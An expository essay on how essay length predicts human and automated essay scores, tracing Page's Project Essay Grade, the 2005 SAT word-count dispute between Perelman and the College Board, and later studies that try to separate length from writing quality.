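# Essay length as a predictor of human and automated essay scores

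## How people and programs score essays

Longer essays tend to get higher scores. Education Week (1995) noted this pattern among human raters in an article on an early grading program, and the programs that testing companies fit to human raters' scores show it too. It matters most in large examinations where candidates write a timed impromptu (an essay on an unseen topic in a short fixed time) and the mark can affect a college place or a teaching licence. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, addressed the complaint that length was the best predictor of essay scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. A word count is easy to obtain, but it doesn't measure whether an essay makes sense, and the construct (what the test is meant to measure) is writing ability, which can't be counted so easily. Why length and scores are so closely related depends on how people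 and programs score essays.

Most large testing programmes score holistically. A reader goes through the essay once, judges its overall quality against a written guide and gives it a single mark, usually from 1 to 6. Ellis Page, who built the first scoring program, wrote in his chapter of Shermis and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring* (2003) that this method is popular because more detailed scoring is very expensive.

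A single overall mark depends on who gives it. Blood's literature review *Automated Essay Scoring* describes how testing bodies usually address this. They train readers on a common scale, often in just one session of practice marking, and then have at least two of them score each essay. They want the readers to agree because a candidate's result should not depend on which reader scored the essay.

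### Measuring agreement between readers

Suppose two readers mark the same five essays.

| Essay | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |

Exact agreement is the share of essays with identical marks, here 40%. Adjacent agreement usually means the share on which the marks differ by at most one point, here 80%. This second measure is generous, because a reader who gave every essay a 4 without reading any would be in adjacent agreement with every mark of 3, 4 or 5.

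Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both readers' marks average 4. Multiplying the two marks' distances from 4 for each essay and adding the results gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 7. The largest total that marks with this much spread could give is 10, so the correlation is 7/10, or 0.70. Its square, 0.49, is the shared variance, which is usually taken to mean that one reader's marks statistically account for 49% of the differences in the other's.

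Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for agreement by chance. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the average squared gap between the two marks and E is the average squared gap over every possible pairing of an A mark with a B mark. Here D is 6/5 = 1.2 and E is 4, so kappa is 0.70, the same as the correlation. The two differ when one reader is harsher. If reader B took a point off every essay, the correlation would stay at 0.70 and kappa would drop to 0.56.

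Page and Petersen (1995), in *The Computer Moves into Essay Grading*, put the usual correlation between two human judges at about 0.50 or 0.60, according to Education Week (1995). Averaging scores from more readers improves reliability. If two single readers correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k readers (roughly, how well it would match the average of another k) as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.50, two readers reach 0.67 and four reach 0.80. Each extra reader costs as much as the last but adds less reliability, which is why testing companies took an interest in machine scoring.

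Readers can also give similar scores for different reasons. Blood recounts a 2001 study in which Shi had native and non-native speakers of English score essays from a Chinese university. The two groups gave similar scores, but the native speakers attended more to content and language, and the non-native speakers more to organisation and length. High agreement therefore doesn't show how much weight each reader gives to length. Carl Bereiter, in his foreword to Shermis and Burstein, recalls that in the 1980s Sarah Friedman mixed professional writers' essays in with students' work, and the holistic raters did not give the professionals particularly high marks.

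### Project Essay Grade

Page had taught high-school English, where one assignment could mean a weekend spent grading 150 papers. In December 1964 he began Project Essay Grade (PEG) at the University of Connecticut, and the College Board soon gave it pilot funding. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page (1967) wrote that he wanted to simulate the marks that human judges give, "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". He left the deeper analysis of an essay for later.

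He coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. The more familiar terms are construct and proxy.

For the first trial, Page took 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, and at least four teachers judged each one independently. His team guessed which countable features might go with the teachers' judgments and wrote routines to count them, while clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. A standard multiple-regression program then gave each feature a weight, so that the weighted sum of the counts came as close as possible to the teachers' marks. Later systems kept this method. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe the leading systems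 of the 1990s as fitting their models to a few hundred essays on one topic, with scores from as many human raters as possible.

PEG measured thirty proxes. The table lists some of them, with each one's correlation with the teachers' marks, its weight in the equation and its stability across two essays the same pupils wrote about a month apart.

| Prox | Correlation with marks | Weight | Stability |
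|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of word length | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Words on a list of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 | 0.65 |
| Commas | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.23 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs | 0.06 | −0.11 | 0.42 |

Together, the thirty counts correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' combined marks and accounted for about 50% of the variance in those marks. Length had the largest weight. An essay one standard deviation longer than another, but equal on the other 29 counts, has a predicted mark 0.32 of a standard deviation higher.

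On its own, essay length was a middling predictor, accounting for only a tenth of the variance in marks, much less than the measures of word length did. Those measures overlap so much that the regression gave most of their joint weight to one of them. Multiplying each prox's weight by its correlation with the marks gives a rough estimate of its contribution, since the thirty products add up to the variance the proxes explain together. Length contributes 0.10 of the total 0.50, and the spread of word length contributes 0.16. Any such division is partly arbitrary when features overlap, but by these figures the first PEG relied on much more than essay length.

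An equation with thirty weights will predict grades better for the essays used to fit it than for new ones. Page therefore fitted the weights on one group of essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students, which four teachers also graded. He printed the correlations among the five judges under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" and later disclosed that it was Judge C. Its correlations with the teachers ran from 0.48 to 0.53 and averaged 0.50, while the teachers' correlations with one another ran from 0.44 to 0.61 and averaged 0.55. Page called the five indistinguishable from a practical point of view, which is fair, though the computer agreed with the teachers slightly less than they agreed with one another, and their own agreement was low.

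Later versions of PEG did better. In a blind test for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces many American admissions and licensing tests, Page's group fitted PEG to 1,014 essays by applicants for teacher certification and tried it on 300 more. Its scores correlated with those of six human judges at 0.74 on average, and Page claimed that it predicted human judgments better than three human judges could. Part of that advantage is statistical, because one reader's mark reflects that reader's quirks. A formula fitted to many readers' marks averages out much of this quirkiness but keeps any bias the readers share.

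### Length inside the equation

Leah Larkey and Bruce Croft, in their chapter of Shermis and Burstein, trace PEG's use of the fourth root of the word count to an article Page published in 1994, and report that it always accounted for a large proportion of the variance there. The fourth root is often attributed to PEG in general, but it belongs to this later version. Page's 1967 paper reports correlations "after transformation" without naming a fourth root, so it does not settle whether the earlier version used one.

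Taking the fourth root of the word count shrinks the differences between long essays. An essay of 81 words gets a value of 3, one of 256 words a 4, one of 625 words a 5 and one of 1,296 words a 6. Going from 3 to 4 takes 175 extra words, and going from 5 to 6 takes 671. This stops a few very long essays from dominating the fit. But the value still rises with length without limit, so as long as length has a positive weight, padding (extra text without extra content) raises the predicted score, by less and less per word.

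Larkey and Croft also came close to running a length-only baseline, which scores essays by word count alone. For a set of essays on a legal argument, marked on a seven-point scale, they ran a regression with eleven simple text features, and only the fourth root of the word count was selected. On 50 new essays, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the human scores, with 24% exact and 66% adjacent agreement. Classifiers trained on the words that distinguish better essays from worse ones reached a correlation of 0.79, with 32% exact and 84% adjacent agreement. The words in an essay therefore predicted the human scores much better than the word count did, at least on this small sample.

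In Larkey and Croft's first three sets of essays, the regression no longer selected length consistently once it included the word-based classifiers. They think the two kinds of measure probably captured the same patterns, because an essay needs a certain length to hold many of the words that count in its favour. A program can therefore reward length even without a length feature.

Incremental variance helps to separate length from the features that go with it. It is the share of the differences in scores that a measure explains beyond what length already explains. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.60 with length and at 0.50 with a measure of vocabulary, and that vocabulary and length correlate at 0.50. Length alone accounts for 36% of the differences in scores and vocabulary alone for 25%, but because much of what they explain overlaps, together they account for only about 41%. The incremental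 variance of vocabulary is therefore about 5 percentage points.

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two things when a third is held constant statistically. Write a for the correlation between score and length, b for that between score and vocabulary, and c for that between length and vocabulary. The partial correlation of score and length, with vocabulary held constant, is

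(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

With the numbers above, this is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47, so length still predicts the score among essays with equal vocabulary. The 0.47 isn't necessarily bias, because vocabulary is only one part of good writing and length may be correlated with other parts that nobody measured. The estimate is only as good as the measure of quality held constant, which is a problem in nearly every correlational study of essay length.

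### Three objections to scoring by computer

Page and Petersen listed three general objections to their enterprise, and Page restated them with his replies in his 2003 chapter.

The humanist objection is that a computer cannot understand or appreciate an essay, so people should reject its judgments. Page answered with a variant of Alan Turing's test, in which a machine wins if a questioner cannot tell its written replies from a person's. In Page's version, six human raters and a computer, each behind a door, score 300 essays, and their scores are compared. Page wrote that one can pick out the computer because it agrees best with the others. But agreement is not enough to show that scores are valid, since a program that only counted words would also do fairly well on this test. Attali and Burstein point out that scoring by length alone could yield agreement rates almost as good as human ones,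 though such a system is clearly not valid. They regard the humanist objection as perhaps the hardest to reconcile, and note that some high-stakes tests address it by keeping a human rating on every essay, as the GMAT did when it used ETS's e-rater program as a second rater.

The defensive objection is that the computer may succeed only with essays written in good faith. Page conceded that his research for ETS had covered only motivated candidates. He proposed routines to flag bizarre essays for human inspection (PEG had one for common vulgarities) and observed that testing programmes already set aside unreadable or off-topic papers. He admitted, however, that PEG had not been shown to detect bad faith comprehensively. He associated bad faith with mischievous or hostile students. A candidate who pads an essay is neither, and sincerely wants a good mark, so a routine that looks for bizarre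 essays may not flag the padded one.

The construct objection is that the proxes, the features the program counts, merely accompany good writing. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares them to books in a house. A house with three walls of books probably belongs to a well-read person, but anyone can buy books, and decorators buy them by the foot. One of Page's answers was that his thirty proxes predicted teachers' ratings of creativity about as well as their ratings of mechanics (0.71 against 0.69), which seemed to show that a machine could handle more than commas and spelling. But he also found that judges' ratings of different traits correlate highly, since many judges apply one overall opinion to every trait, so the proxes may have predicted that opinion rather than creativity itself.

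He also argued that nobody could easily coach a writer on thirty or forty variables at once, and that a writer who had mastered them all would probably be a good one. The second claim is plausible. The first depends on how evenly the variables count. In the 1967 equation, essay length and the spread of word length together accounted for just over half of the explained variance, so coaching a writer on those two alone could raise the score considerably.

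Page's main reply was to ask how we know that the human judges are qualified. Testing bodies check how well each judge's scores correlate with the others' and do not invite back those who correlate poorly. The program's scores correlate well enough to pass this check. Page acknowledged that the testers might drop the one judge who is really qualified, and I suspect he conceded more here than he intended.

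If most readers give length too much weight, this procedure will keep those readers, drop the others, and produce the scores used to train the next program.

The construct objection thus applies to people as well as machines, and for length the question is whether word count is a sign of good writing, a source of bias in the scoring, or both. It is plausibly a sign of good writing, because a fluent writer with something to say will usually produce more words in a short fixed time than a halting one, and an argument needs room for its reasons and examples. But a reader or a program may also reward the extra words themselves, in which case length is construct-irrelevant, meaning that it affects the score without being part of the ability being measured. Both could be true. Length could be good evidence of quality among candidates who write naturally, get more credit than that evidence deserves,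 and then lose much of its value once candidates learn that longer essays score higher. Correlations from ordinary essays cannot separate these possibilities, because length and quality tend to vary together, so separating them requires essays in which someone has deliberately changed one without changing the other.

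## The 2005 SAT essay and the word-count dispute

In March 2005 the College Board, which owns the SAT, added a writing section to the test. Education Week had reported in February that the section would have its own scale of 200 to 800 points and count for a third of the total score. It consisted of 49 multiple-choice questions on grammar and style and a 25-minute essay. Two trained readers each gave the essay a holistic score from 1 to 6, and the College Board added the two scores for a total of 2 to 12. If the readers disagreed by more than a point, an expert reader resolved the difference.

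The essay made up a quarter of the writing score, or about a twelfth of the whole test. It attracted far more argument than that weight would suggest, much of it about word counts.

### Perelman's count

Les Perelman, later a critic of automated scoring, was one of the directors of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he attended a conference panel on the new SAT essay in March 2005. According to *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005), a New York Times article, it seemed to him that the longer sample essays got the higher scores whatever the student had written. A College Board representative told him he was jumping to conclusions, so he went to his hotel room, counted the words and put the counts in a spreadsheet.

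Over the next few weeks Perelman went through all 54 graded samples the College Board had made public: 15 in a booklet sent to high schools, 23 on its website and 16 "anchor" essays used to train readers. The shortest essays, typically about 100 words, scored 1, and the longest, about 400 words, scored 6. In between, score and length matched almost exactly. He said that if you graded the essays by length without reading them, "you'd be right over 90 percent of the time".

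Winerip held up a sample essay too far away to read, and Perelman correctly guessed that it had scored a 4 from its bulk and shape. Salon's *Testing, testing* reported that he guessed the scores of ten out of ten sample essays in the same way. Because these were also sample essays, his success is little evidence of how well the rule would predict scores on the essays that candidates actually submitted.

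Perelman also objected to the official guide's instruction that readers not penalise factual errors. One sample essay with a perfect 6 described two shots fired at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The bombardment actually took place in early 1861 and involved some 4,000 shot and shells. College Board officials defended the policy as a necessary allowance for a short, high-pressure test. But it makes a long essay easier to write, because candidates can fill space with invented facts without losing marks. Perelman advised candidates to write as much as possible and include lots of facts, made up if necessary.

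Some students followed the first half of that advice immediately. Emily Rackleff, a high-school junior in Oregon, told Salon that she and her friends heard about the "MIT study" on the way to the test on 7 May, three days after Winerip's article. "So we all tried to write as much as possible," she said.

### What a 90 percent hit rate means

People have often misreported Perelman's figure. PrepScholar, a test-preparation site, called it "a nearly 90% correlation", but Perelman was describing how often a guess based on length exactly matched the official score. That rate can be higher or lower than the correlation.

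A rule that scored every essay one point higher than the readers did would correlate perfectly with their scores but never match them. If the readers gave 90% of essays a 4, a rule that always predicted 4 would match their scores 90% of the time, but it would not correlate with them because its predictions never vary.

When essays are spread evenly over the six scores, the two measures are more closely related, but 90% accuracy is still far from equivalent to a correlation of 0.90. A rule that is right 90% of the time and otherwise misses by one point has a correlation of about 0.98 with the true scores, while a rule with a correlation of 0.90 gives the exact score for only about half the essays. Perelman's claim, taken literally, was therefore much stronger than the version PrepScholar printed.

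The claim was also imprecise. In his interviews that May and his Los Angeles Times article, *New SAT*, he gave no correlation coefficient and did not explain how close a guess had to be to count as right. In a radio interview carried by Connecticut Public, *MIT Professor Finds Fault with SAT Essay*, he said only that the correlation was the highest he had ever seen in test data.

### The College Board's study

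College Board officials told Winerip that length and score were correlated, though less strongly than Perelman said. In February 2007 Kobrin and colleagues, who worked for the College Board, published figures from 2,820 real essays written at the first three sittings, in March, May and June 2005. From each sitting they used the two prompts with the most candidates, one set on the East coast and one on the West, making six in all. They sampled at random within ethnic and language groups, and took extra essays from several groups to keep each group's average score close to that of all its candidates.

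Temporary staff counted the words and paragraphs in each essay, and noted whether it reached the second page and whether the writer used "I". A second person recoded about a tenth of the essays. The two word counts were within two words of each other 77% of the time and within fifty words 94% of the time. Some counts were evidently rough, which if anything makes the link between length and scores look a little weaker than it was.

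The average essay had 290 words and scored 7.1 out of 12. Word count correlated with essay score at 0.62, close to what earlier studies had found. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across the six prompts. It was 0.65 for both male candidates and Asian candidates, and 0.59 for both Black candidates and Hispanic candidates, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. By these figures, an essay 100 words longer than another tended to score about 1.3 points higher.

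Word count alone accounted for 39% of the variance in scores. Kobrin and colleagues then added the other features to see how much each one contributed beyond length:

- Reaching the second page added about 1.5 percentage points.
- Writing in the first person, which went with slightly lower scores, added 1.1.
- The number of paragraphs added 0.1.

Critics had accused the SAT of rewarding the formulaic five-paragraph essay. Five-paragraph essays did have the highest average score, 7.7, compared with 5.6 for single-paragraph essays. But essays with more paragraphs usually have more words, and once the researchers controlled for word count, the number of paragraphs made very little difference. They had not yet checked how many of the five-paragraph essays followed the formula.

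Many students believed that an essay had to reach the second page to do well. About 84% of the essays did, and they averaged 7.4, compared with 5.3 for the rest. Adjusted for word count, the averages were 7.2 and 6.5, so length accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

The remaining 0.7 of a point is harder to interpret. When two essays have the same number of words, the one that reaches the second page may just be in larger handwriting, which doesn't make it better written. Readers may have responded to how long an essay looked. But small handwriting can also be harder to read, and because the word counts were imprecise, the second-page figure may include some of the effect of actual length.

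Kobrin and colleagues concluded that the correlation was "not nearly as high as previous critics have claimed". They also argued that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, one of the things readers are supposed to reward. They cited a 329-word essay that received a perfect 12 and a 220-word essay that received an 11 as evidence that a high score did not require a very long essay.

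The 220-word essay is a good counterexample to the idea that readers only looked at length, but it is a very unusual one. The overall trend predicts a score of about 6.2 for an essay of that length, and if the errors around the trend are roughly bell-shaped, only about one essay in several thousand would exceed its predicted score by so much. Chiara Coletti, a College Board vice president, had already told Salon that short essays that accomplish a great deal exist but are rare, and that length and score should generally go together.

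The study's figures allow a rough conversion from the 0.62 correlation to a hit rate. Predictions from word count had a typical error of 1.36 points on the 12-point scale, or about 0.7 on the six-point scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, the predictions would fall within half a point of the six-point score for about 54% of essays, compared with a little over 40% for giving every essay the average score. Word count therefore helps, but on ordinary essays it is right far less than 90% of the time.

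### Why the published samples matched so well

Even if Perelman counted every sample correctly, his conclusion about the test as a whole could still be wrong. The samples were meant to show teachers, students and readers what each score looks like, so they had to cover the full scale. Most real candidates score in the middle, where essays differ less in quality and small differences in length do little to predict the score. A set with many more 1s and 6s will show a stronger correlation between length and score, even if readers apply the same standards to every essay.

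The size of this effect can be estimated. Let r be the correlation among ordinary essays, and let k be the spread of scores in the selected set divided by their spread among ordinary essays. If average length rises steadily with score, and lengths vary equally around that average at every score, the correlation in the selected set is

kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

Scores on ordinary SAT essays had a standard deviation of 1.7 on the 12-point scale. Scores spread evenly over the six levels would have a standard deviation of 3.4, twice as large, so k is 2. With r at 0.62, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.85. The choice of essays alone raises the variance shared by length and score from 38% to 72%.

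That is still well short of what a 90% hit rate needs. The next table compares three cases. The first uses Kobrin and colleagues' figures for ordinary essays, the second spreads the same kind of essays evenly over the scale, and the third shows what it would take for length to predict the right score 90% of the time.

| | Ordinary essays | Spread evenly over scores 1 to 6 | Needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
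| Extra words per score point, on average | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Variation in length at each score (standard deviation) | 64 words | 64 words | 19 words |
| Correlation of length and score | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Essays whose score length gives | just over half | just under half | 90% |

The first row matches Perelman's samples, which went from about 100 words at a score of 1 to about 400 at a score of 6, also 60 words per point. He was right about the average relationship. But ordinary essays with the same score vary so much in length that neighbouring scores overlap heavily, and a 290-word essay could easily be a 3, a 4 or a 5. For his rule to work as well as he said, samples with the same score must have varied in length less than a third as much as ordinary essays do.

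Samples chosen as clear illustrations probably vary less than ordinary essays. Someone choosing an essay to illustrate a score of 4 will tend to pass over odd cases, such as a brilliant short essay or a long one that never gets to a point. The scores of published samples are also settled, whereas ordinary scores include some disagreement between readers. College Board officials admitted to Winerip that it had been a mistake not to release any good short essays, and Coletti promised to change that.

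This explains much of Perelman's result, but it doesn't fully clear the College Board. Sixteen of his samples were the essays that readers trained on. A journalist who took the readers' course recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *How I Gamed the SAT* that the course counted a trainee's score as wrong if it differed from the prescribed one. If length almost perfectly predicts score in the training essays, trainees can learn to score by length even if no one intends it. Neither Perelman's count nor the College Board's study tested whether readers did this.

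### Allowing for writing skill

Perhaps candidates who wrote long essays were simply better writers. The figures from Kobrin and colleagues allow a partial check, because they include the candidates' composite scores for the whole writing section. Word count correlated with the essay score at 0.62 and with the composite at 0.42, and the essay score correlated with the composite at 0.73. The partial correlation of word count and essay score, with the composite held constant, is

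(0.62 − 0.73 × 0.42) / √((1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.42²)) = 0.313 / 0.620,

or about 0.51. So among candidates with the same composite, those who wrote more still tended to get higher essay scores.

The problem with this calculation is that the composite includes the essay score. If two candidates have equal composites and one did better on the essay, that candidate must have done worse on the multiple-choice questions. Holding only the multiple-choice score constant would be cleaner, but the study does not report that score's correlations with word count and essay score. They can be estimated by assuming that the essay counts for a quarter of the composite and the multiple-choice score for three quarters, with both scaled to have the same spread. The multiple-choice score then correlates at about 0.30 with word count and about 0.56 with the essay score, and the partial correlation between word count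 and essay score is about 0.57.

On either figure, better grammar and editing skills explain only a small part of the link, since multiple-choice questions about sentences don't measure whether someone can build an argument. Kobrin and colleagues suggested an experiment using essays that have the same topic and examples and differ only in length.

### Milo Beckman's survey

In 2010 Milo Beckman, a 14-year-old at Stuyvesant High School in New York, retook the SAT and got a higher essay score. This annoyed him, because he thought the second essay was worse. It was longer, but one of its claims turned out to be false. According to Salon (2010), he wanted to know whether Perelman's finding would hold for real essays as well as published samples. He asked other students on Facebook how many lines they had written and what they had scored, and got 115 replies.

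Good Morning America's *Has Teen Unlocked the Secret to a Better SAT Score?* (2010) reported Beckman's finding that longer essays almost always scored higher. Beckman put the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance at 10⁻¹⁸. That probability measures how sure one can be that some link exists, and a large enough sample will produce a tiny probability even from a weak link. His figure implies a correlation of about 0.7 with 115 essays, but a correlation of only 0.17 would have produced the same probability with the 2,820 essays in the College Board's study.

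The correlation of 0.7 is slightly higher than the College Board's 0.62, but it comes from much weaker data, which The Harvard Crimson later described as crowd-sourced from friends for a statistics class. The students reported their own essay lengths and scores, and those with striking results may have been more willing to respond. Length was also counted in lines, which depends on handwriting.

Beckman's best idea was to compare each student's own essays. He said that every student who had taken the test more than once scored at least as high on their longer essay. Because the same person wrote both essays, this partly answers the objection that able students write more. But the essays could still differ in quality. A student may write a longer and better essay on a topic that suits them, and one who retakes the test has had more practice. The College Board told the programme that it admired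 Beckman's diligence but disagreed with him, saying that longer essays often convey "nuanced, persuasive arguments" more effectively.

Perelman later combined Beckman's results with the College Board's and other data in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. He estimated that length and score shared 40 to 60% of their variance for essays written in 25 minutes, and much less when writers had more time. The low end of that range is close to the College Board's own figure of 39%. By then the two sides were close on the number but still disagreed about whether scores on a good writing test should be so strongly related to length.

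### The end of the essay

The College Board later redesigned the SAT and made the essay optional. In January 2021 it announced, in *An Update on Reducing and Simplifying Demands on Students*, that it would drop the essay after June, except in states that required it as part of the SAT they gave during the school day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) named Delaware and Oklahoma among these states and noted that few colleges still required essay scores. Yale's dean of undergraduate admissions welcomed the decision and said the optional essay had been of limited value. In explaining the decision, the College Board said that the pandemic had sped up its plans to simplify the test and that students had other ways to show they could write an essay, but it did not mention the dispute over length.

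## Human judges when length is separated from quality

Perelman and the College Board came to similar estimates of how strongly length predicted SAT essay scores (the College Board's correlation was 0.62), but they never agreed on whether readers were rewarding better writing or length itself.

The College Board's case for length is that an argument needs room. Another is that fluency is part of the writing ability being tested, as Paul Deane argued in 2013. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) cite him in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* and think length may be especially relevant in a foreign language, because writers who have to search for words have less attention left for content.

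They also describe a study of primary-school writing by Pohlmann-Rother, Schoreit and Kürzinger (2016). Text length correlated at 0.62 with ratings both of overall quality and of meaning and purpose, but at only 0.09 with ratings of grammar and spelling. If readers simply gave longer texts higher marks, the grammar and spelling ratings should have risen with length too.

Readers may use length as a shortcut for judging quality, since scores follow length closely even when the scoring guide doesn't mention it. Readers score many essays quickly, and they can see how long an essay is before reading it. Isaac Bejar suggested in 2011 that trainers could weaken this habit by showing readers essays of different lengths at every score. But Barkaoui (2010) and Attali (2016) compared experienced readers with new ones and found a slightly stronger link between length and scores among the experienced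 readers. Experience may teach readers that length is a good sign of quality, or it may just teach them to rely on it.

### Holding language ability constant

*Wordiness* (Powers, 2005), a short review for ETS, covers research on the length and quality of written answers. Most of the studies found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70. Powers recommended two kinds of study. Correlational studies could rule out length as a cause of high scores if the two were unrelated, and experiments could establish whether length changes the score. Since nearly every study finds a strong correlation, correlational studies rarely settle whether length causes high scores.

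Fleckenstein and colleagues' first study drew on 2,722 eleventh-grade students at academic schools in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to respond to a prompt from the TOEFL, ETS's test of English for non-native speakers, on whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Two trained ETS readers scored each of the 2,389 valid essays from 0 to 5. The essays averaged 311 words and a score of 3.35.

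The researchers combined each student's English grade, confidence in writing English, and reading and listening test results into a single measure of proficiency. They reasoned that if length were a fair sign of ability, it should correlate strongly with proficiency and do little to help predict scores once proficiency was known. Length and proficiency correlated at only 0.36. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and country explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding length raised this to 62%. Among students with equal proficiency and the same background, an essay 82 words longer (one standard deviation) scored about 0.3 of a point higher.

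The 24-point increase probably overstates what length adds. In an ordinary regression, a predictor can't add more than the square of its standardised coefficient. That coefficient was 0.41 for length, so length could add at most about 17 points, which would still be a lot for a word count. The discrepancy may arise because the statistical model re-estimates the proficiency measure each time the researchers add a variable.

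But this doesn't prove bias, because the proficiency measure, like the SAT's multiple-choice questions, doesn't test the ability to build an argument. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later studies add measures of vocabulary, grammar and writing in the student's first language.

### Scores for separate qualities

Another way to test whether readers use length as a shortcut is to ask them to score several qualities separately. If they do use it, length should affect even the scores for qualities that have little to do with it. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, did this for ETS with 930 essays, half on each of two topics. Trained readers gave each essay six scores, which the researchers compared with the holistic scores from the original test. Each cell of the table gives the figures for the two topics.

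| Quality | Correlation with word count | Correlation with holistic score | Correlation with holistic score, length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.35, 0.35 |
| Organisation | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.35, 0.24 |
| Vocabulary | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.44 |
| Sentence variety | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.49, 0.48 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.47, 0.55 |
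| Mechanics | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.28 |

The holistic score correlated with word count at 0.89 for one topic and 0.90 for the other. The six separate scores also correlated highly with one another, but these correlations fell sharply when the researchers held length constant. They concluded that length largely caused the high correlations, and that readers might distinguish the six qualities better if the test limited how much people could write.

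Two features of the study make its correlations unusually high. First, Lee and colleagues told readers to give any essay under about 90 words the lowest score on all six qualities because it was too short to judge. If lengths followed a bell curve, this rule affected roughly one essay in eight. It can't explain the correlations with holistic scores, which came from the original test. Second, the sample was deliberately chosen to include many very good and very poor essays, and its holistic scores were nearly twice as spread out as those of the German and Swiss students. By the range formula used above for Perelman's SAT samples, doubling the spread of scores raises a correlation of 0.60 to about 0.83.

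The results for the six qualities partly support the College Board's argument. Length correlated most strongly with development, which takes space, and least strongly with mechanics (spelling and punctuation), which doesn't. Still, 0.60 is a high correlation for mechanics. The rule about short essays probably explains some of it, and the judges' general impression of the writer may explain more.

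Holding length constant can also remove part of what the six scores legitimately have in common. If a single ability leads people to write longer essays, develop their points and choose better words, then length is a rough measure of that ability, and adjusting for length partly adjusts for the ability too. The correlations in the last column would then be lower even if no reader noticed how long an essay was.

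Lee and colleagues also picked out essays whose six scores were uneven. Some of these groups are small, but they give an idea of what readers valued:

- Long essays that were strong on everything except mechanics (24 essays, averaging 371 words on one topic and 345 on the other) had average holistic scores of 5.2 and 5.1 out of 6.
- Short essays with good mechanics but weaker scores elsewhere (33 essays, averaging 131 and 153 words) averaged 2.8 and 3.1.
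- Nine essays of 224 words on average, close to the typical length, had very good grammar, sentences and mechanics, and averaged 4.4. The average for all essays was 3.6.

The third group shows that readers did notice good writing in essays of ordinary length.

### More time and familiar topics

Perelman argued in 2012 that the link between length and scores comes mostly from the use of timed impromptu essays. People who have 25 minutes to write about something they have hardly thought about can't do much research or revision, so they differ mainly in how much they write. He estimated that length and score share 40 to 60% of their variance when writers have 25 minutes, about 20% when they have one hour, and 10% or less when they have 72 hours. These figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.63 to 0.77, 0.45, and 0.32 or less.

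Perelman also cited a 1990 study by Norton of untimed essays with a 1,250-word limit, written for a first-year psychology course, in which length and grade shared only 1.7% of their variance. He pointed out that most writing assignments in college and at work have an expected length, and that longer papers within that range are generally no better than shorter ones.

The theory is plausible, but Perelman's data don't isolate the effect of time. They came from his own assessments at MIT, several College Board reports and Milo Beckman's survey, so the writers, topics and readers changed along with the time limit. MIT students are also a select group. If their writing ability varies less than that of SAT candidates, anything correlated with ability will predict their scores less well.

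A word limit causes a similar problem because it makes essays more alike in length. The range formula also applies here, with the spread of lengths in place of the spread of scores. The next table shows how the SAT correlation of 0.62 would change if lengths varied less and everything else stayed the same.

| Spread of essay lengths, compared with the SAT | Variance shared by length and score |
|---|---|
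| The same | 38% |
| Half | 13.5% |
| A third | 6.5% |
| A sixth | 1.7% |

Halving the spread in length brings the figure below the 20% that Perelman gave for one hour, but matching Norton's 1.7% requires cutting the spread to a sixth. SAT essays had a standard deviation of about 28% of their average length, and a sixth of that would be under 60 words for a 1,250-word essay. Students tend to write close to a limit, so a spread that small is possible, but the limit probably explains only part of Norton's result. Her students were also writing about material they had studied, and Perelman notes that Powers's review found length mattered less when people wrote about something they knew.

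Law exams help separate time from familiarity, because students write under time pressure about material they have studied for months. Researchers at Brigham Young University analyzed more than 5,000 first-year exam results from over 800 students. According to FindLaw, an extra 923 words was associated with a grade increase of only 3.3 to 3.4. The ABA Journal reported that typing speed had no statistically significant relationship with grades. So a time limit alone doesn't necessarily produce a strong link between length and scores, though law students are another select group and their exams are much longer than an SAT essay.

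The correlation between length and human scores also varies a lot among school essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports it for two collections that researchers use to test scoring programs. It was 0.71 for ASAP 2.0, which consists of argumentative essays by American school students, and 0.18 for ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. Length therefore accounted for about half of the variance in scores in ASAP 2.0 and 3% in ELLIPSE. Given that variation, a handful of points from different tests can't establish how quickly the effect of length declines as writers get more time. A proper test would assign similar students at random to different time limits, keep the topic the same and report how much their essays varied in length.

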